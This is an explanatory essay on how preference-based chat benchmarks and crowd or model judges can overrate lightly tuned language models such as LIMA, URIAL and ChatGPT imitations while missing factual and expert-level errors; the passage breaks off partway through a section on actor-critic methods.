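# Why general chat benchmarks can miss expert-level deficits of lightly tuned models

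## Lightly tuned models and how chat benchmarks score them

General chat benchmarks rank language models by preference. A grader, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and models whose answers win more often rank higher. This suits open-ended questions, for which nobody can write an answer key. But a non-specialist may well prefer a fluent, well-organized answer that contains a mistake only a specialist would catch, and that vote counts as much as any other. This matters especially for lightly tuned models, which have had very little training as assistants, because much of the early evidence that so little training is enough came from non-experts and model judges choosing between answers to everyday questions.

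### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they give a neural network a vast amount of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which has learned many facts and skills from the text but continues documents and does not reliably answer requests. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked the base model LLaMA-13B for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. It listed "increasing the money supply" three times, with small additions.

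Developers then train the model further on selected prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer similarly. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or training on demonstrations. Many developers go on to preference optimisation, in which people or models compare pairs of answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a reward model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes demonstrations followed by preferences as the typical sequence in safety training.

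A lightly tuned model has had only a little training after pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference optimisation. Other instruction datasets of the time ran to millions of examples. Even the smaller LLaMA models were pretrained on a trillion tokens, more than a million times as many as in LIMA's dataset.

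Light tuning can also mean training few weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can add the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA usually trains under 1 per cent of a model's parameters. The number of weights trained does not determine the number of examples used. A developer can run LoRA on a million examples, and Zhou and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a thousand.

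### Three claims in one hypothesis

To explain why a thousand examples might do, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, meaning here the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. They drew a corollary: a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model sufficiently. A good deal hangs on "sufficiently", and it is easy to run together three different claims:

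- Fine-tuning adds no knowledge.
- A few examples are enough to bring out what the base model already has.
- The resulting model is as good as one that has had heavy training.

Even if a base model already has the knowledge it needs, a few examples may not be enough to bring it out. The model could know all the necessary arithmetic and still need a hundred thousand worked problems to use it reliably. If fine-tuning added nothing and a few examples brought out everything, a lightly tuned model would match a heavily trained one, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim.

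Vergara-Browne and colleagues say the hypothesis was never precisely defined. They propose measuring the length of the shortest computer program that can reach a given score on a task with access to the base model. The program may contain training examples, added weights or only a prompt. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, their unmodified base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. This strongly supports the view that eliciting a base model's abilities takes little added information, at least on this task.

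Gaining the last few points can take far more information. SmolLM3, a smaller model, levelled off on the same problems only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Its best score was then 58.4 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for the version that had its developers' full post-training. Part of that gap may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems. Earlier critics took the hypothesis to imply that performance levels off after a few examples, and they found that on many tasks it does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this finding and include a target score in their definition, so "a little information is enough" always means enough to reach a stated score.

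A preference test provides direct evidence about only the last of the three claims, and only to the extent that the graders could judge the answers. Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers' choices to infer where a model's knowledge comes from. But a crowd worker who cannot check an answer about organic chemistry provides very little evidence about whether the answer is correct.

### From two answers to a score

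Zheng and colleagues put the Federal Reserve question to LLaMA-13B and to Vicuna-13B, which they had fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B on conversations, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment, and described the response as relevant and accurate. Vicuna's answer was certainly the better of the two, but it warns that mortgage and credit-card rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. An economics student would catch this error, because bond purchases push bond prices up and so tend to push yields and borrowing costs down. The tally counts the comparison as a win for Vicuna and does not record the error.

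A win rate summarises a model's comparisons over many prompts, but researchers count ties differently. If a model wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 45, its win rate is 35 per cent when only wins count, 44 per cent when ties are excluded, 45 per cent when a tie counts as half a win, and 55 per cent when a tie counts as a full win. Zhou and colleagues used the last method for their headline result, that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases.

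With dozens of models, and not every pair meeting equally often, a leaderboard needs a way to combine the results. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each model *m* a strength ξ, and sets the probability that *m* beats a rival *m′* at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference in strength between two models. Suppose model A beats model B in three votes out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength exceeds B's by ln 3, about 1.10. If B beats C in two votes out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the difference is ln 2, about 0.69. The differences add up to 1.79, which puts A's odds of beating C at 6 to 1, a predicted win rate of 86 per cent, even if no vote has compared the two directly. Real votes never fit this neatly, so the operators use logistic regression to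 find the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescale them into the published scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions that the method depends on, including an unbiased sample of comparisons and a chain of match-ups connecting every model to every other. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) point out that preferences between texts need not be transitive. Graders may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking can represent. Each vote also enters the regression only as a one or a zero, so the reason for it is lost.

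Operators can estimate part of why voters prefer an answer by adding style to the regression. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, did this with answer length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists). Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for the next largest. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational and that a longer answer may also be a better one. The correction removes the average effect of length and formatting, but it can't detect errors because the adjusted scores are still based on voters' preferences.

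### The chat benchmarks

Four benchmarks of this kind appear often. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, across eight categories from writing to maths, and a GPT-4 judge usually scores the answers out of ten. AlpacaEval has a fixed set of instructions and a model judge that compares answers in pairs, and a later version corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. *JudgeBench* (2024) examined a judge, also called Arena-Hard, that must write its own answer before comparing others. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting.

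Chatbot Arena has since become a company and renamed itself Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from its paid evaluations at $100 million. Arena's *FAQ* still gives Bradley-Terry as the ranking method. MT-Bench is much older than current models, but *FairJudge* (2026) still names it beside Chatbot Arena as a framework for scalable evaluation. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were clearly influential by 2024, when Feuer and colleagues observed that many papers reported solely or primarily on these two and MT-Bench.

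### Answer keys, experts and baselines

A ground-truth benchmark scores responses against an answer key. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, which a program can mark. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the drawbacks of such benchmarks: the questions are closed-ended, test items can leak into training data, and for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard or impossible to establish. These are good reasons to collect preferences as well, but the two kinds of test often disagree. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena and 0.94 between two ground-truth collections, HELM and LiveBench, but only 0.40 between HELM and Arena-Hard. Because the sample is so small, the exact figures deserve little weight.

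An early sign of the same split, in lightly tuned models specifically, is in a table near the end of Zheng and colleagues' paper. They compared versions of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA after different amounts of fine-tuning:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 0.26 | 4.54 |
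| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |

A Vicuna model tuned on 3,000 conversations nearly matched one tuned on a dataset some 77 times larger on MT-Bench, but scored almost ten points lower on MMLU. A reader who saw only the MT-Bench scores would conclude that the extra data had been wasted. Alpaca, tuned on a similar number of tokens to the first Vicuna, scored higher than that model on MMLU but much lower on MT-Bench. The two Vicunas tied on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the gap does not appear on every factual test.

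Whether the small Vicuna has a deficit depends on the comparison. It scores two points higher on MMLU than its own base model, so fine-tuning did it no visible harm, but it has a clear deficit against the same base model with heavier tuning. The gap to GPT-3.5, which scores 70.0 on MMLU, is larger still, but GPT-3.5 started from a different base model, so tuning cannot explain all of it. A human practitioner is a separate standard, because two models can tie while both give advice that no practitioner would endorse.

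Testing against that standard requires someone qualified to read the answers and either choose between them or mark each against a rubric. Chiang and colleagues validated the public's votes by having "experts" re-judge 160 comparisons, but these were graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the public 73 to 83 per cent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate over Llama-2-13B was 81 per cent among the public and 87 and 89 per cent with the two checkers, so the public had slightly overrated the weaker model. A graduate student with a search engine can check a date or a definition, but it takes a physician to notice that an answer about a drug left out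 the question a physician would have asked first.

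## LIMA: 1,000 training examples judged by crowd workers

Much of the later work on small instruction datasets builds on LIMA, a May 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta. To test the superficial alignment hypothesis, they fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 examples and collected its answers to 300 prompts. Crowd workers then compared each answer with one from another model.

### The training and test sets

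The paper's introduction describes 750 questions and answers from community forums and 250 examples that the authors wrote by hand. Its table of sources gives a slightly different picture:

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
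| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the authors | 200 | 334 |

The first four rows make up the 750, though wikiHow publishes how-to articles and r/WritingPrompts is a forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote only 200 of the other 250 and took the remaining 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, lightly editing some. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but just over half of the answer text, so LIMA was trained on a lot of long, step-by-step prose.

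Zhou and colleagues selected heavily for style. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took the top answers to highly rated questions if those answers scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. They wrote other answers themselves, keeping to one tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it. Stack Exchange votes also select for content, since programmers vote on programming answers and physicists on physics answers. LIMA's training answers had therefore been through something closer to expert review than its test answers, which crowd workers judged.

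For the test set, the authors took 70 question titles from r/AskReddit, a general discussion forum, and wrote the other 230 prompts themselves, based on their own and their friends' interests. One group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but they acknowledge in a footnote that "significant contact" between the groups led to shared assumptions that are visible in the data. This probably helped LIMA a little, because its test questions were more like its training questions than a stranger's would have been.

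The authors also chose which saved version of the model to use by hand, judging its answers to 50 further prompts. The usual automatic measure, how well a model predicts unseen text, was no help because it got worse during training while ChatGPT's ratings of the answers improved.

### What the crowd preferred

LIMA had five opponents. Alpaca 65B was the same base model, which Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The other four were DaVinci003 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, as they stood in April 2023. Crowd workers read a prompt and two answers, imagined that they needed the help themselves, and said which answer was significantly better or that neither was. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI alignment research) with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", gives the full split. The last column here counts each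 tie as half a win:

| Opponent | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | Opponent better (%) | LIMA's win rate, ties as half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 63.5 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54.5 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 45.5 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 30.5 |

The paper's abstract adds LIMA's wins and ties together. LIMA's answers were "equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, to Bard's in 58 per cent and to DaVinci003's in 65 per cent. Graders strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 per cent of its comparisons with LIMA, more than three times as often as they strictly preferred LIMA. The Bard figure is the most misleading, because Bard won more of those comparisons outright than LIMA did. The technology news site The Decoder ran the headline *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*, which shows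 how easily readers can mistake such a figure for parity.

Even "equivalent" overstates the result, since graders who chose that option said only that neither answer was significantly better. *MetaAI* estimates what they would have chosen without it, assuming that preferences follow a normal distribution and that a tie means a preference too weak to report. LIMA would then win 29 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4, 45 per cent against Bard and 54 per cent against DaVinci003, which is close to the results of counting each tie as half a win. The narrow gaps also deserve some caution. If each of the 300 prompts received one vote, the nine-point difference in outright wins that separates LIMA from both Bard and DaVinci003 falls just short of the usual 95 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

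Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed, so it is the best evidence about fine-tuning data. LIMA clearly won with one fifty-second of the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that more data always makes a better assistant. But the result doesn't separate better content from better presentation. Alpaca's training answers came from an OpenAI model, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes them as often having a "plain and basic style". Crowd workers may have preferred LIMA because its answers showed more knowledge, explained more, or simply reflected its training on long, carefully formatted answers.

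### Agreement among the graders

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same comparisons and instructions, and its verdicts followed largely the same pattern. It rated LIMA's answer above its own 19 per cent of the time. They also measured agreement between graders on 50 shared comparisons. Each pair of graders scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Crowd workers agreed 82 per cent with each other, 81 per cent with the authors and 78 per cent with GPT-4. The authors agreed 78 per cent with each other and 79 per cent with GPT-4.

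With half points counted, two graders who voted at random, and called ties as often as the crowd did, would score about 53 per cent. The real figures are well above that, so the graders were clearly responding to something in the answers. It could have been accuracy, but it could equally have been layout, length or a confident tone. If ten people who can't read Latin choose between two English translations of a Latin poem, they may well all choose the smoother one, whether or not it is more faithful. Agreement shows that a second grader from the same pool would probably vote the same way, but to find out whether the votes are right, someone has to compare them with the facts or with experts' verdicts.

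The authors and GPT-4 do not provide that comparison. The authors are language-model researchers with no special expertise in medicine or tax. GPT-4 can miss the same errors as a lay reader, as it did when it wrongly praised Vicuna's answer about the Federal Reserve as accurate.

One of LIMA's published samples contains an error that almost anyone could catch. When a user asks for an imagined eyewitness account of the Apollo 11 landing, LIMA gives the time of the first step to the minute but has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. Another sample is much harder to check. A user plans to drug a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA replies with guidelines for dosing dogs with diphenhydramine, an antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues rightly present this as a safety failure. But if a worried owner had asked about the same drug for a good reason, a crowd worker could have judged whether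 the reply was clear and polite, but only a vet could readily have said whether the dose was right.

### The authors' own checks

Zhou and colleagues also rated 50 random LIMA answers without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 as failures. The sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 5 and 24 per cent. They judged whether each answer met the requirements of the prompt, so it is unclear how carefully they checked the facts. Of the 50 prompts, 43 called for a format that appeared in LIMA's training data, so Zhou and colleagues added 13 that did not, for a total of 20 unfamiliar prompts. On these, LIMA gave 9 excellent answers, 7 acceptable ones and 4 failures. This is nearly as good as its overall result, which suggests that LIMA was not just copying templates.

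The experiment on conversation is, if anything, better evidence for the hypothesis than the headline result. LIMA was first trained without dialogues, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. Six examples with special formatting produced a similar improvement on requests for structured documents, such as a marketing plan with named parts. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how to converse, so it very likely had the ability already. Lay readers can judge these tasks, because anyone can see whether a reply follows from what came before.

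The evidence for the claim about quantity is weaker. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Stack Exchange sets of increasing size, generated five answers to each test prompt, and asked GPT-3.5 to score their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The score stayed flat as the training data grew up to 16-fold. Filtering the data had a larger effect. With 2,000 training examples, the model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered data.

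Under the scoring instructions that Zhou and colleagues print in an appendix, an answer earns a 3 if it is relevant, clear and complete but short on detail. More detail raises it to 4, and useful insight to 5. For a 6 it must also be easy to follow, "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". The instructions use the word "correct" only to refer to GPT-3.5's own verdict. A model could therefore become more accurate from one training set to the next without scoring higher, as long as its answers stayed equally detailed and well organized. The flat curve shows that extra examples of one kind soon stop making answers look more helpful. Testing whether they also stop improving accuracy requires questions with right answers, such as those in a later retest of LIMA's data on mathematics.

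### What the experiment left out, and the argument over it

Zhou and colleagues did not test LIMA on any benchmark with an answer key, recruit graders by expertise, or set out to include questions that only a specialist could judge. *MetaAI* mainly criticises the missing benchmarks. Its author found no standard test in LIMA's bibliography and argued that users care more about whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write code that works than about which answer a crowd prefers. The author also objected to the safety result. LIMA had responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, but Zhou and colleagues had written most of the prompts and had not put them to the other models, so there is no other result to compare with the 80 per cent.

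Commenters on the post pushed back. One called the critique overstated and guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. The commenter also pointed out that GPT-4 was then the best model available, and so a much harder opponent than a model trained with resources similar to LIMA's. On that view, winning outright even 18 per cent of the time is respectable for a model trained on a thousand examples. Both points are fair defences of LIMA as an engineering result, but they do not show that its answers were accurate.

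Another commenter argued that benchmarks such as MMLU measure capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. If so, running them would have revealed little about LIMA. The Vicuna figures are evidence against this, since more fine-tuning data raised the same base model's MMLU score by almost ten points. The critic had also argued that a few examples can never rule out harmful answers. A third reply called this a non-sequitur, because ruling anything out was never part of the hypothesis. The critic then objected to the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, and conceded that Zhou and colleagues never say what counts as sufficient.

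In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of test missing from LIMA, using other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They fine-tuned each on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on a set of more than 56,000 shorter, trivia-like examples. GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts and preferred the models tuned on LIMA's data. The models tuned on the larger sets did better on a collection of 34 benchmarks that included MMLU.

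The small number of examples was not the cause, however. When Jha and colleagues trained models on a random 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger sets, the models matched those trained on the full sets on the benchmarks but did poorly when GPT-4 judged their answers. A mixture of 1,000 examples from each source did well on both. This supports Zhou and colleagues on quantity but undercuts their choice of test. A thousand examples did much to teach a model the kind of answer they resembled, and the preference test measured only one kind.

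### URIAL: three examples and no tuning

Lin and colleagues asked whether a base model needs fine-tuning at all. They first compared tuned models with their base models token by token. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and ranks every possible next token. The position is unshifted if the base model ranks the tuned model's choice first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower.

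Across 1,000 examples, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted and 92.2 per cent were unshifted or marginal. In three pairs of models, about 5 to 8 per cent were shifted. Many of the shifted tokens were words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" was unshifted. The differences also shrank as an answer went on.

This is more direct evidence than a preference vote, and it fits the view that tuning mostly changes style. But the base model is given the tuned model's preceding words at every position, so its own mistakes never affect its later predictions. The averages also give every token equal weight. Suppose the tuned model writes the correct dose of a drug and the base model ranks that number second, behind a wrong one. The position counts as marginal, but the base model on its own would have given the wrong dose.

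Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that does not change the model's weights. It contains general instructions and three example answers: a refusal to help torture a friend, advice for a detective questioning a suspect, and a list of renewable energy sources. The two longer answers open with a greeting and use numbered points.

They tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts, 30 per cent of them from LIMA's test set. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 of the prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the other 200 for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored higher with URIAL than its tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower, 4.33 to 4.47.

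This evaluation did score factuality, but GPT-4 assigned the scores, including on questions about medicine and finance. Human annotators approved 94.1 per cent of a sample of GPT-4's explanations, but this again measures agreement. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the open models were weak on coding, maths and science topics, with or without URIAL, and that tuning may still be necessary for coding and maths.

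### Later tests of prompting against tuning

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. Four of their comparisons show the pattern, with scores out of ten:

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
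|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher only on the first turn, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. It scored clearly lower on newer and stronger models. Its second-turn scores are low partly because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. With two-turn examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its tuned version's 7.73.

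Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings but no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the same model with mismatched answers in the examples. It scored 6.99 with the correct answers and 6.24 when they replaced each answer with one to a different question in the same category, which kept the style appropriate but made the content wrong. With answers from unrelated categories, which were wrong in style as well, it scored 4.13. Content mattered, but a mismatch in style lowered the score far more.

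They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on identical data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two scored almost equally on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. A few good examples in a prompt can therefore provide much of the benefit of light tuning for a single answer, at least according to GPT-4's scores on these tests.

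## Imitations of ChatGPT: crowd ratings against factual tests

Zhou and colleagues collected votes on LIMA's answers but did not test the model against an answer key. In the same month, May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open base models on ChatGPT's answers, asked crowd workers to compare the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's, and ran the same models on standard tests of knowledge and skill.

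*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* uses the term "model imitation" for training one model on the answers of a proprietary one. Anyone who can send questions to the proprietary model can collect its answers, which costs far less than hiring people to write good ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are both imitations, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard. By the spring of 2023, many people in the industry expected closed models to lose their advantage soon. Seven of the paper's eight authors had built an imitation called Koala, and they write that the quality of such models "initially surprised" them.

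### Broad and targeted imitation

Gudibande and colleagues tried two kinds of training data. For broad imitation, they wanted a model that behaved like ChatGPT on any request, so they gathered conversations that users had already posted online. About 50,000 came from the website ShareGPT, after removing duplicates and non-English text. They added some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers. In a sample from ShareGPT, about a third of the requests were for a piece of writing, a sixth were for code, and another sixth were general questions.

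The imitation models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, fine-tuned on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest dataset is 200 times the size of LIMA's, so these models are lightly tuned only compared with their pretraining. LLaMA-13B was pretrained on roughly 6,700 tokens for each token in that dataset.

For targeted imitation, the researchers chose the task of answering short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark whose answers come from Wikipedia. They took ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They showed ChatGPT five of the ten at random, asked for similar ones, and repeated this until they had 6,000 pairs. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds a second task, summarization, with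 ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages as training data.

### The ratings and the scores

71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared answers to 255 prompts that were not in the training data. They saw an imitation's answer beside ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but the same reasoning applies to any question that takes training to check, and the researchers did not remove other technical subjects.

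The workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure counts each tie as a full win, as LIMA's headline figure does. Two equally good models would each score 70 per cent if graders called 40 per cent of the pairs ties, so the result is consistent with the imitation only matching ChatGPT.

The tests with reference answers gave a very different picture. Natural Questions counts the share of questions for which the model's answer exactly matches a reference answer. The summarisation score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person:

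| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (%) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | not applicable | 31 | 39.9 |

After broad imitation, the 13B model answered fewer factual questions correctly than before, and only about half as many as ChatGPT. The 7B model's score fell even more. Targeted imitation raised both models' scores, and the 13B model gained 7 of the 11 points that separated its base model from ChatGPT. The targeted set had only 6,000 short examples, while the broad set had tens of thousands of long conversations.

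Broad imitation did help with summaries. The 7B model closed more than a third of its gap to ChatGPT and came within half a point of the version trained on summaries, though Gudibande and colleagues call the improvement slight. A summary's quality depends largely on its form, so one would expect imitating ChatGPT's style to help.

The study also varied the amount of data and the size of the base model separately. Adding more of the broad imitation data brought little or no improvement on Natural Questions, MMLU, a coding test or grade-school maths, and sometimes lowered scores. Larger base models did steadily better on all four. The crowd's ratings followed a similar pattern, levelling off as the data grew and rising with model size. So the workers could tell a stronger base model from a weaker one, and their mistake, if they made one, was rating the best imitation so close to ChatGPT.

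### How far to trust the fall in factual accuracy

The drop from 20 to 15 may not mean that the model forgot anything, because exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently from the reference answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another trivia benchmark, where the reference answer to a question about a country is "Abode of Peace", a name for Brunei. A model that answers "Brunei" gets no credit. Training on long conversations could well make a model wordier, and a wordy answer is more likely to fail. Gudibande and colleagues told the models to answer in one or two words, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

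The same doubt applies to the gain from targeted imitation. The 6,000 examples taught the models to answer in a few words, as the benchmark requires, and some of the seven-point gain may come from that. ChatGPT's own 31 per cent could be too low, since ChatGPT also tends to answer at length. The safest conclusion is that broad imitation produced no visible gain in factual accuracy, even though crowd raters judged the model nearly equal to ChatGPT. It is much less certain that broad imitation also reduced accuracy.

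The finding of no gain may also depend on the training recipe. Vicuna-7B, another imitation of ChatGPT, scored higher on MMLU than its base model after training on 370 million tokens, though it stayed far behind GPT-3.5. Gudibande and colleagues stopped at 150 million tokens and made only one pass over the data.

### What the imitations learned

To find out why the raters were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues compared the 13B imitations with ChatGPT on features of style. They also generated a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt. ChatGPT does not answer the same prompt identically twice, so the match between its two answers is a rough ceiling for any imitation:

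| Feature | LLaMA, untuned | Imitation, 20M tokens | Imitation, 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
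| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The largest imitation matched ChatGPT's tone and use of lists about as closely as ChatGPT's own answers matched each other. It had learned the tone by 20 million tokens, and most of the remaining data taught it when to use a list. An authoritative tone is acceptable in a model that is usually right. ChatGPT also sounded authoritative 98 per cent of the time, but it scored twice as high as the imitation on Natural Questions.

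On prompts designed to draw out offensive text, the imitation models also became less toxic with more training, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues therefore recommend imitation for developers who already have a strong base model and want to avoid paying for demonstrations.

### The actor-critic answer

The paper prints in full one pair of answers to a user who asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by trial and error, for instance to play a card game. REINFORCE trains a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. After a game, it raises the probabilities of the moves the program made, by more if the final score was high. A poor move with a strong hand may still end in a high score, so the program needs a great many games before good and bad luck average out.

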